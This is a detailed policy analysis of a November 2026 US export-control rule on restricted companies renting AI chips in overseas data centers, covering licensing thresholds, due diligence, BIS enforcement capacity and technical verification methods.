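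Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold to restricted companies before publication have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license if they want to continue. An operator that first crossed the threshold on November 20 needed a license immediately.

An operator has to obtain a license by the deadline, not just apply for one, and BIS can take 90 days or more to decide. An operator that applied on the first day of the period could still be waiting on the last. One that spent December investigating its customers' owners would have to stop the service while it waited, unless BIS decided quickly.

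An operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions." This penalty is unusual because BIS normally treats acting without a required license as a violation. BIS may have chosen this wording because an operator that continues an old service hasn't clearly made a new export or transfer. The threat is serious for a data center that needs more Nvidia chips, but much less so for one that plans to use its current chips until they wear out.

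A separate, conditional 30-day allowance covers chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect. AIAIAI.FYI gives the last date as December 21. Thirty days after November 19 is Saturday, December 19, so BIS presumably moved the date to the following Monday.

Companies could not comment on the rule before it took effect. Johnson explains that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, less than a month before existing providers must comply, so BIS has little time to fix any problems commenters find.

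The rule may be harder to interpret because licensing officers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to decide what officials elsewhere meant by words such as "indirect" and "linked." BIS's press release attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

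### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems" like those that online retailers and social media companies use to predict what a user might want next, such as a video or a pair of shoes. BIS reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to large Chinese internet companies, which use many chips to make recommendations to customers outside China.

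The same chips can run a recommender system in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. An operator that rents out whole machines often can't see what its customers are running. It could ask for a written promise, but that is weak evidence from a restricted company that has a reason to describe its work as recommendations. The technical distinction between the two workloads is also becoming less clear, because companies are building recommender systems with methods borrowed from language models.

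When a company rents chips for both exempt and non-exempt uses, it is unclear which chips count. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 5,000 H200s in Osaka for recommendations, which are exempt, and 500 for a shopping chatbot, which is not. If only the chatbot's chips count, their total TPP is about 7.9 million and the operator needs no license. If any non-exempt use makes all 5,500 count, the total is about 87 million. The first reading fits the purpose of the exception much better, but the operator would need a reliable way to keep the two groups of chips separate.

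### Renting is easier to license than buying

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, but it usually applies a presumption of denial when a restricted company wants to buy the same chips.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | License for the chips? | BIS's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Have its Japanese subsidiary buy one H200 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Buy H200s from the United States for a data center in Shenzhen | Yes | Case by case, if the applicant meets the January conditions |
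| Rent 757 H200s from a Japanese operator in Osaka | No | None |
| Rent 758 H200s from the same operator | Yes | Case by case |
| Rent 5,000 B200s from the same operator | Yes | Case by case |
| Rent 5,000 B200s from an operator in Texas | No | None |

A restricted company's Japanese subsidiary can't easily buy even one H200, but it can rent hundreds without a license and apply for a license to rent thousands. The old and new rules therefore treat the same company very differently, although the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls."

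BIS has good reasons to be more lenient about rentals. The customer can't ship rented chips to China, and the operator can cut off the customer's access if it learns of military use. BIS can also write conditions into the license, such as a limit on the number of chips or a ban on certain customers. If BIS refused every application, restricted companies would have a stronger reason to use smugglers or Chinese-made chips.

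These advantages do little to reduce the danger BIS emphasizes most, because the customer keeps the weights of any model it has already trained. On that ground alone, I don't see why a rental of 5,000 B200s should get a friendlier review than a purchase of 50. But the comparison depends on how officials use their discretion, since they can still refuse every application for large-scale training and approve only those for less worrying work.

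Under the January policy, BIS also reviews applications case by case, but it sets nine conditions, so applicants know what they must show. BIS's summary of the November rule lists no similar conditions for rentals outside China. An Osaka operator may therefore have to work out from BIS's questions what evidence would persuade the agency.

### Five countries where almost every buyer needs a license

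The November rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement has no computing threshold and doesn't depend on who will rent the chips. A seller needs a license to send even one H200 to a Malaysian hospital for its own research, but not to send one to a Japanese hospital.

BIS considers the five countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion," meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up where US rules don't allow them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower country status under US export rules. The threat gives a government such as Malaysia's a reason to investigate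 data centers that BIS can't easily inspect.

Trade statistics partly support the concern about diversion. Nanos and colleagues found that China records importing about 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Most of the gap doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that don't need a license. However, units from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of about $350,000 to $450,000, which is much more typical of AI servers. This is reasonable evidence that AI chips have been moving through those countries to China, but it isn't evidence about rentals. A license requirement for the five countries addresses smuggling more directly than it addresses remote access.

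The same rule restores older license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced with its worldwide requirement. These countries include the United Arab Emirates, another important location for data centers. Chip designers in countries that now face a license requirement also have fewer ways to convince a foreign factory that their chips don't need a license. Without that change, a company in Singapore might have avoided buying an American chip by designing its own and having it made in Taiwan.

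The exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent depends on certain reports, which Stan describes as monthly reports by the US-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, which is usually the seller. As a law firm, Morrison Foerster is more likely to be precise about this. If it is right, an American data center company in Malaysia could lose its exemption through its supplier's mistake.

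The exemption doesn't cover § 744.24. An American company can buy 10,000 B200s for a data center in Malaysia without a license if it rents them to American and Malaysian customers and the necessary reports are made. But it needs a license if it will rent 334 of them to a Chinese company. BIS won't learn of that rental from the monthly reports alone unless they include the data center's customers.

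### What BIS learns about remote users

An applicant needs a license under § 744.24 because it knows that a data center will supply more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. The application therefore reveals at least one such arrangement to BIS, even if it does not list the customers. Officials can then ask who the customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the chips.

The November rule is less definite than the January list requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarizes it as a duty to investigate customers and report some shipments, but describes no duty to send BIS a list of everyone who rents the chips. An operator could therefore have a complete file on its customers that BIS would see only if BIS requested it.

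Other parts of the EAR contain the detailed reporting and application rules. Part 743 covers special reports that exporters must make, part 748 covers applications, and part 762 covers records that companies must keep. The November rule amends all three. The report for US-headquartered buyers probably belongs in part 743. BIS's summary doesn't mention remote users in connection with that report, and a report on shipments would normally identify the seller, the buyer and the goods.

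A report also gives BIS less control than an application because no official has to approve it. If an exporter reports that it delivered 10,000 B200s to an American company in Malaysia last month, BIS can ask questions, but the chips are already there. With an application, officials can ask questions before the chips ship and refuse the license if the answers don't satisfy them.

The five-country requirement may produce more information about cloud customers than § 744.24 does. A Malaysian operator with no American parent must apply to BIS for every purchase, whoever its current customers are. If it orders 2,000 B200s, officials can ask whom it expects to serve before any restricted company has signed a contract. A Japanese operator with the same plans doesn't need to apply unless it expects to exceed the threshold. If it rents 300 B200s to a Chinese company, BIS receives neither an application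 nor a report about the rental.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS addressed both future rentals and whether some earlier data center projects for restricted companies already needed licenses before November 19. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about the earlier projects contestable.

A broad reading of the old rules has some basis in BIS's wording. BIS states in the November rule that a license was already required to export advanced chips "for" restricted companies. Unlike "to", "for" could cover a sale to someone else on a restricted company's behalf. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner bought 5,000 H200s in 2025 after a Chinese company agreed to rent all of them for their entire useful life. BIS could argue that the Chinese company was the real end user and that the Malaysian company did little more than house the machines. Its case would be even stronger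 if the seller knew that the chips would support military or weapons work, since the EAR already restricted that.

But the argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud service, because of BIS's 2009 opinion on computing capacity, which Wiley cites in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In the November rule, BIS describes the controls on data centers as "new restrictions." It would have had little need for them if the old rules already covered the same rentals. The rule's 90-day period also lets operators of existing services apply for permission to continue, which makes more sense if BIS thought that many of those services were lawful.

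I think Wiley has the better argument for a data center that served many customers and added a Chinese one later. A data center built from the start for a single restricted company is a closer case. A court would probably ask who paid for the chips, who chose them, and whether the operator could have rented them to anyone else.

If the original exports were illegal, General Prohibition Ten could apply to the chips' continued use, in addition to any penalties for the exports themselves, and a license for future rentals might not remove that prohibition. An operator that applies for a license before February 17 also has to tell BIS about a service it has been providing, perhaps for years. If BIS might treat that service as evidence of an earlier violation, the operator has a reason to drop the Chinese customer quietly and never apply.

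## How far remote use can be verified

If an operator in Osaka keeps a large Chinese customer and never applies for a license, its chips stay in the same racks and use about the same power as they would for a Japanese customer. BIS would therefore need evidence about the customer to detect the violation, and an honest operator needs much the same evidence to find out whether it has to apply.

Identifying a remote user means establishing four facts: which company signed the contract, who owns it, who is using the machines, and what they are computing. Proof of one is often weak evidence of the others. For example, a certificate of incorporation shows that a Singaporean customer exists, but not that its own engineers hold the passwords.

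| Question | What the operator can observe | What the exporter can observe | What BIS can observe | What could expose a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed the contract? | The contract, company documents and payments | Names the operator supplies | Names in a license application, if there is one | A company registry, or a payment from a different company |
| Who owns the customer? | Public filings and the customer's own answers | The same, usually with less access to the customer | Public filings, intelligence and other agencies' records | A shareholder list, an annual report or an investor's announcement |
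| Who is using the machines? | Accounts, login addresses and requests for technical help | Almost nothing after delivery | Records it requests, and tips | Login records, a reseller's invoices or a former employee |
| What are they computing? | The number of chips, their power use and network traffic | Almost nothing | What the operator or customer reports | Technical records, or a published model that needed the chips |

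The operator has the best view of all four, but it also loses revenue if it discovers that it can't serve a customer.

An operator can most easily verify which company signed the contract. It can compare the customer's documents with a government registry and check whether the payments come from an account in the same name. These checks can catch an invented company, but they are much less useful against a front company, a real company that acts for someone else, because its documents may all be genuine.

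Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips into China, often through shell companies and intermediaries in places with little enforcement capacity. Smugglers have to get servers across a border, but a front company that rents chips only has to share access to an account, so customs officers have no shipment to find.

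### Ownership registries

An operator that knows its customer's name still has to find the customer's ultimate parent. Most government ownership registries are of limited help, and the United States has largely stopped collecting ownership information about its own companies.

The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law, was meant to make millions of companies report their beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control them. In August 2026, the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) permanently exempted companies formed in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains that only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons. Companies formed in the United States had already been exempt since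 a March 2025 interim rule, which the final rule adopted with few changes.

If a Chinese group forms a Delaware company that rents 1,000 B200s in Osaka, the Delaware company doesn't have to tell FinCEN who owns it. This makes little difference to the Osaka operator, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public, but it matters more to BIS, because federal investigators could have requested the records.

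The decision also makes the November rule's exemption for US-headquartered buyers harder to check. If a newly formed Delaware company orders chips for Malaysia, the seller has to establish where the company's managers work and who ultimately owns it. FinCEN will probably have no record of the owners to compare with the buyer's answers.

Other countries differ in how much ownership information they make public. For most companies, Britain publishes the names of people who own or control more than 25 percent. Singapore collects similar information but generally lets only public authorities search it, although anyone can buy a list of a company's registered shareholders. In the European Union, the Court of Justice struck down general public access to beneficial ownership registers in 2022 because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. An operator can therefore check some customers in a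 few minutes but has to ask others for documents and trace their ownership across countries.

Even a complete beneficial ownership registry would not settle every case, because registries mainly identify individuals, while BIS's chip rules depend on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A company run entirely from Singapore is probably not restricted, even if a Chinese citizen owns it. A large Chinese group may have so many shareholders that no individual reaches the 25 percent threshold. For such a group, a stock exchange filing or annual report would be much better evidence than a registry.

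### Users behind the account

The company that signs the contract may not be the one using the chips. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 B200s from a data center operator in Osaka, the operator might see one account and one monthly payment, whether the reseller has one customer or 50. The operator can ask for the customers' names and reserve the right to audit the reseller's records. But the reseller has a reason to refuse, since the operator could use the names to offer those customers a lower price.

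The reseller may have the same problem with its own customers. Each additional intermediary makes the operator rely on another company's checks, and there may be nobody in the chain who knows both who owns the chips and who uses them. BIS could ask each company in turn for its records, which works best when every intermediary is in a country whose government will help.

Login records provide more direct evidence. An operator usually knows which account started a job and which network address it connected from. A connection from Beijing to a supposedly Japanese customer's account would be a good reason to ask questions. A connection from Singapore proves much less, because the address may belong only to the last computer in a chain of connections. Working hours don't help much either, since Beijing, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur share a time zone.

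Shared passwords also make remote use hard to verify. Companies can require each engineer to use a separate account and log in with a physical security key. This makes casual sharing harder and leaves better records, but it can't establish whom the engineer is working for. A contractor in Osaka might log in from the approved building with the correct key, then send the finished model to a client in Shanghai.

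Invoices, payment records, requests for technical help and the customer's own announcements can reveal remote use. AI developers sometimes describe the chips they used when they announce a new model, and investigators can compare the description with what the developer could lawfully have bought or rented. This evidence arrives late, however, because the developer already has the model by then.

A correct answer can also become wrong if the customer later sublets its chips or sells itself to a Chinese group. The operator can require customers to report such changes, but a customer that wants to hide one is unlikely to report it.

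Foreign law may limit what the operator can collect or hand over. Login records usually identify individual engineers, so European data protection law would apply to many of these records. Japanese law protects the secrecy of communications, which may restrict how closely an operator can inspect its customers' traffic. These laws don't generally prevent an operator from asking for a customer's ownership documents, but they could make it reluctant to send BIS detailed records of users' activity.

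China's law is more restrictive. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. A Shenzhen operator that gives its supplier a list of customers for a license application could argue that it is answering a business partner. That argument would be much weaker if BIS agents later asked for its login records, because BIS has told its own auditors that its special agents have "full law enforcement authorities."

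### When a provider avoids finding out

An operator that is honestly mistaken about a customer hasn't necessarily broken the November rule, because the license requirement depends on "knowledge." Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer it from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts.

Suppose two operators in Osaka each rent 400 B200s to the same Singaporean reseller, which secretly sublets them to a Beijing start-up. The first operator asks who will use the chips, receives a plausible list of Japanese companies, checks it and finds nothing wrong. The second notices that the start-up is paying the reseller's bills and tells its staff not to ask why. Neither has seen the sublease, but BIS could reasonably infer that only the second operator had knowledge of it.

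Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter doesn't have to verify a customer's statements unless the EAR expressly require it or there is a "red flag", a circumstance that suggests a forbidden buyer, user or use. The exporter has to look into any red flag, and if it can't resolve its concerns, it should stop the transaction or ask BIS for a license.

The November rule's duty of "robust due diligence" is probably such an express requirement, so an Osaka operator would be unwise to rely on its customers' unsupported answers. But BIS describes the diligence as part of complying with the license requirement, so it is unclear whether an operator that checked no customers but had no restricted ones would have violated anything.

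The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the most specific advice about what to look for. It lists 11 red flags for chip sales. Some are familiar signs of a shell company, such as a customer with almost no presence online or a reported end user whose address belongs to a law office. Others include a buyer whose ultimate parent's headquarters the seller can't determine, and a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it ordered.

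One red flag applies directly to remote users and arises if a buyer that provides IaaS "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. The wording does not mention the users' parent companies, so a provider could truthfully give this assurance about a Chinese group's subsidiary that is headquartered in Singapore. Elsewhere in the guidance, BIS tells sellers to investigate where the ultimate parent of the company buying the chips is headquartered, but this does not cover the parents of the companies renting them.

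The same red flag is of little use for H200 exports under the January 2026 policy. A data center operator in Shenzhen will almost always have Chinese customers, so it can't give the assurance. The seller learns nothing new from that and must focus on whether any of those customers is a prohibited party.

BIS also recommended that sellers request a copy of a new customer's business license, find out when the company was formed, and get a written statement about what it will do with the chips. BIS considers it a best practice for suppliers to visit the data center themselves or send an independent certified auditor. The reliability of an audit depends on the auditor, though. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, describes fake compliance audits among the methods smugglers have used to get American hardware.

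BIS advised extra scrutiny for data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. A standard server with eight H200s uses up to about 10.2 kilowatts:

10,000 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 980 servers ≈ 7,840 H200s

Those chips would have a total TPP of about 124 million, or ten times the November threshold. An operator can exceed that threshold with 95 such servers, which use slightly less than 1 megawatt before cooling. A seller that carefully checks only 10-megawatt sites would therefore miss many data centers that could need a license.

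BIS issued this guidance mainly to warn about AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. At the time, a seller who knew that a data center would train models for a Chinese company did not need a license unless the seller also knew of such a use or another control applied. Under the November rule, the seller may need a license even if the model is an ordinary commercial chatbot. An unanswered question about a provider's Chinese customers is therefore more serious than it was in 2025.

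*BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, interprets the May 2025 announcements as preparation for more cases that rely on the high probability standard. Such cases would make deliberate ignorance riskier, but BIS would still have to find out what the provider had seen and chosen to ignore, perhaps by obtaining its emails or persuading an employee to talk.

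### What BIS can inspect

BIS checks exported goods mainly by sending someone to look at them. An end-use check can take place before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. Officials rate the check favorable if the user is complying, unfavorable if there are signs of a violation, and unverified if they couldn't complete it, for example because the company refused access or couldn't be found.

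The number of people available for this work is small and somewhat uncertain. In testimony to a House committee in July 2026, the head of BIS asked for money to raise the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). But at another hearing that year, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers conducting checks overseas at only 11, according to the Lokmat Times.

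Both figures may be right. Auditors noted in May that Congress had recently provided money for more officers, so Kessler may have counted posts that were funded but not yet filled. The smaller figure is also close to the 12 officers that BIS had in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

Kessler described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread too thin." The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, and he requested $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The request for BIS as a whole was $450 million, up from $235 million the year before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes a request for 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. That figure is almost certainly the total, although Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding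 Increase for FY 2027* reports it as the number of positions the money would add.

The five-country requirement will also give licensing officials more work, and their part of BIS has grown very little. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that the enforcement staff grew by 76 positions, to 247, while the licensing unit grew by one, to 218. The 2027 request would add 38 engineers and technical experts to the licensing unit.

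BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year, for all kinds of goods. For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks in fiscal year 2024, when there were about 1.79 million exports:

1,786,369 ÷ 174 ≈ 10,270

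BIS therefore checked about one export in every 10,000. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because most exports are not sensitive and officials try to check the risky ones. BIS made a similar objection when auditors used total exports to judge its checks on goods that might reach Russia. The share of AI chip shipments that BIS checks would be a better measure, but neither audit provides it.

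The auditors also found that BIS had lost track of some checks. Of the 642 checks it approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its records, and officials had never carried out 23 of those. The goods involved in those 23 were worth about $1.75 million, roughly the price of 58 H200s at $30,000 each. Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists had yet to rate them and send them to a supervisor. Half had been open for more than a year, and managers learned of the backlog from the audit.

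BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disagreed that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks were only one part of it. That objection is reasonable, since BIS also uses intelligence, informants and criminal investigations. But if BIS couldn't reliably track whether its own staff had made a visit, it would probably struggle to track thousands of cloud customers, which can change every week.

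Choosing what to check is also laborious. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. It found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and with spreadsheets. One specialist considered shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not indicate that they used BIS's guide to selecting high-priority checks. The auditors asked BIS to work out how many checks of high-risk shipments would be enough. BIS refused because it thought a fixed target would encourage staff to rush.

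In that audit, BIS defended the checks by pointing out that nearly 20 percent had "unfavorable outcomes." That figure combines the 38 of 676 checks (5.6 percent) that officials rated unfavorable with another 94 that they could not complete. An incomplete check is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. One company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not respond to the officer's request and had no premises there, but BIS still failed to put it on its public list of companies it can't verify.

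Even from a perfectly organized visit, BIS would learn only part of what it wants to know about remote users. An officer in Shenzhen could count 2,000 H200s, compare their serial numbers with the license and ask to see the customer contracts, but couldn't tell by looking at the servers who was logged in. Any list of current users would come from the operator's own software, and it might change after the officer left.

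BIS also needs cooperation to enter the building. Its staff notify foreign governments, companies or both before a visit, and in China the Ministry of Commerce arranges access. A policy BIS announced in October 2022 lets it start restricting a company if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. This gives China a reason to allow visits, but an operator could still have weeks to prepare for one.

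At the 2026 hearing with Kamlager-Dove, lawmakers asked whether China was delaying checks. David Peters, the BIS enforcement chief, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays and agreed that a one-year delay would be unreasonable. His testimony is somewhat reassuring about access for checks, but the auditors' findings suggest that some delays start inside BIS.

Coverage of Southeast Asia may be even thinner. *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, an undated article from the Heritage Foundation think tank, counts one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) cites an advocacy group that referred to reports of two officers for all of China. These figures are second-hand and may be out of date, but they are plausible if BIS has only 11 or 12 officers worldwide.

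The November rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion may achieve more than sending a few more Americans. BIS could also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies involved in evasion. It is harder to know when BIS should be satisfied with a government's efforts. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained how it will measure the rule's success, a question that the investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, makes more pressing.

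### Checking where a chip is

Technical checks could replace some visits. Many proposals start with hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a description of its model, firmware and security settings. Anyone with the right public information can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips already support attestation, mainly so that customers can confirm that a rented machine is secure.

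A valid attestation proves only that a genuine chip with particular settings produced it, not where the chip is, who owns it or who is using it. The same security features can also make it harder to check for forbidden uses. In "confidential computing" mode, which is valuable to customers such as hospitals, the hardware encrypts a customer's work so that neither the operator nor anyone else checking can read it.

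Attestation becomes more useful for enforcement when someone combines it with a measurement of time. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed sending each chip a fresh random number from a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs the number and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

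maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Osaka gets an answer from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers of the server. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 13.6 milliseconds. Forwarding the message to Shanghai through a computer in Osaka wouldn't help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

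A slow response is much weaker evidence, because the chip might be in Shanghai or in Osaka on a congested network. Repeating the test helps, since only the fastest response matters, but a chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no response. The false alarm rate would depend largely on the number of trusted servers, the quality of the networks, and how BIS treated chips that didn't respond. The method also depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could use a computer in Osaka to respond on behalf of a chip somewhere else.

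Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built software that could report a chip's location, starting with its Blackwell generation. Data center operators could choose whether to install it. The software can help an operator show its suppliers that its chips haven't moved, but a smuggler can decline to use it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for exported chips. Kozlowskyj reports that Congress approved it on March 26, 2026, but still describes what it "would" do, so the approval may have been only one step in making the bill law.

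Location checks would help BIS detect servers diverted from Malaysia to China, but would do almost nothing to identify remote users. If a Beijing company rents 5,000 B200s in Osaka, every chip would pass the check because it is where it should be. The H200s that Alder sends to Lantern in Shenzhen would also pass, even if Lantern rented them all to the Chinese military.

### Usage logs and workload classification

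Cloud operators already meter their services for billing, and their records normally show which account reserved which machines and for how long. For the November rule, the most useful record would be the number of chips each restricted customer could use at any moment, since the threshold depends on TPP and not on total chip-hours. An auditor could calculate that number fairly easily from a log of customer names, chip models and times.

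The log shows what an account used but not who was behind it, and it is only as trustworthy as the operator that keeps it. An auditor could compare it with evidence that is harder to change, such as the electricity bill. Suppose an operator has 2,000 H200s in 250 servers, which together use up to about 2.55 megawatts. If the log shows 600 chips idle all month but the building used nearly that much power throughout, the log is probably wrong. The comparison wouldn't show who used those 600 chips, and it wouldn't catch an operator that recorded the right amount of use under the wrong name.

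A chip could in principle sign its own usage records, which would make them harder for the operator to alter. This would require secure counters in the chip or its firmware, and a way to link each period of use to a customer. The customer's name would still come from the operator's account system, so a validly signed record could name the wrong company.

Finding out what customers are computing is harder still, particularly with bare-metal rental, where customers control entire servers without the operator's usual software running between them and the hardware. The operator can still count the servers and measure their power use and network traffic, but it generally can't see the customer's programs or data. With a managed training service, the operator runs the training software itself, so it knows much more about what the customer is computing.

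Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could identify some kinds of AI work from technical information they already have, without reading customers' data. In a large training job, thousands of chips work on the same task for weeks and pause regularly to exchange updates, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. When chips run a finished chatbot, their activity depends more on when people ask questions, and groups of servers can work fairly independently.

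An operator could probably recognize an ordinary large training run from these patterns. The patterns are less helpful when a customer mixes different kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, for example, some chips generate attempted solutions to problems, which looks like inference, while others use the results to train the model. A customer might also change the pattern deliberately, although this would probably waste some of the computing it had paid for.

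Researchers have tested workload classification mostly for routine purposes. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang and colleagues (2022) published labeled records of chip and processor use so that others could try to identify which kind of AI model was running, with the aim of managing a shared computer more efficiently. The people running those jobs had no reason to disguise them, so a classifier that did well on the records might do much worse against a customer trying to fool it.

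Even a good classifier could produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are large training runs. A classifier detects 95 percent of those runs but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other jobs:

correct alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one alarm in 11 would be correct. If the operator first excluded every job that uses fewer than 500 chips, and that left 60 jobs, including all 20 training runs, the same classifier would produce 19 correct alarms and about one false one. These error rates are invented, but the calculation shows why classifying workloads is more practical for a few very large jobs than for everything in a data center.

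A classifier would have difficulty applying the November rule's exception for recommender systems, because they have come to resemble language models so closely. It might still flag a job that suddenly used 5,000 chips instead of its usual 200. The operator would then be sensible to ask the customer for an explanation rather than treat the flag as proof.

A cooperative customer can provide much stronger evidence. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally record fingerprints of the model weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of the run to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. This could show that a declared training run produced a particular model. The method would require changes to the chips' firmware and access to the developer's training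 records, which many companies would consider among their most valuable secrets.

For inference, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested a method called TOPLOC, which stores a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers a model produces while answering. Someone with a copy of the same model can repeat the calculation and check it against the fingerprint. In the tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. A restricted company could use it to prove that it had run a particular chatbot on the chips it declared, but an inspector would still need other evidence of what the company had done with any chips it didn't declare.

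## What has happened to restricted companies' cloud access

US law keeps export license applications confidential, and BIS does not publish the lists of remote users it receives. Public evidence about restricted companies' cloud access comes from company filings, a few market estimates, and news reports that often rely on unnamed sources. The filings are the most reliable, but they cover very few rentals.

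### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

The best estimate of the total is a rough one from the South China Morning Post. As ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports it, remote access to foreign clouds gives China computing equal to about one million H100s in 2026, and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has the same TPP:

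1,000,000 × 15,832 ≈ 15.8 billion TPP

This is about 1,300 times the November rule's threshold. To keep all of this computing without licenses or U.S. data centers, Chinese companies would have to spread it across about 1,300 separate sites.

Nobody can count these chips directly, and the estimate depends on how the estimator converts newer chips into H100s. A B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s by TPP, but only about 2.3 by 16-bit arithmetic speed. The estimate came out in October 2026, before the November rule, so the figure for 2027 is probably a forecast of what would have happened without the rule.

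Much of this computing is in Southeast Asia. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) describes Chinese companies as the dominant customers in the region's rental market. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing, cites figures showing that contracted data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. That total includes ordinary servers, so it can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

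Several people in the industry told Caijing that Chinese AI companies commonly train their models abroad and run the finished models at home, because training needs more computing power. If so, overseas rentals matter more to China's AI development than their share of its total computing would suggest.

Nvidia's accounts don't reliably show where its chips end up. Caijing reports that Nvidia bills customers in Singapore for about 22 percent of its sales by value, but that more than 99 percent of this equipment goes elsewhere.

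Individual deals are easier to compare with the November threshold:

| Reported rental | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, in Norway | 2,304 B200s | 82.9 million | 6.9 | A loan agreement for the chips; a newspaper's reporting for the link to ByteDance |
| Tencent, in Indonesia (planned) | About 6,000 GB300s | About 324 million | 27 | Unnamed sources |
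| Moonshot, in China | 32 servers of B300s | About 13.8 million | 1.2 | Documents that Moonshot disputes |

The GB300 combines Nvidia's own processors with chips like the B300, so the table counts each one as a B300. It also assumes eight chips per Moonshot server. By TPP, the Norwegian rental equals about 5,200 H100s, or roughly 0.5% of the estimated total for 2026. The rest is much harder to trace to particular companies.

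### H200 licenses after January 2026

The January rule soon led to some licenses, but China's government hindered deliveries at least as much as BIS did. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that H200s were not permitted. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had agreed to let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy about 400,000 H200s.

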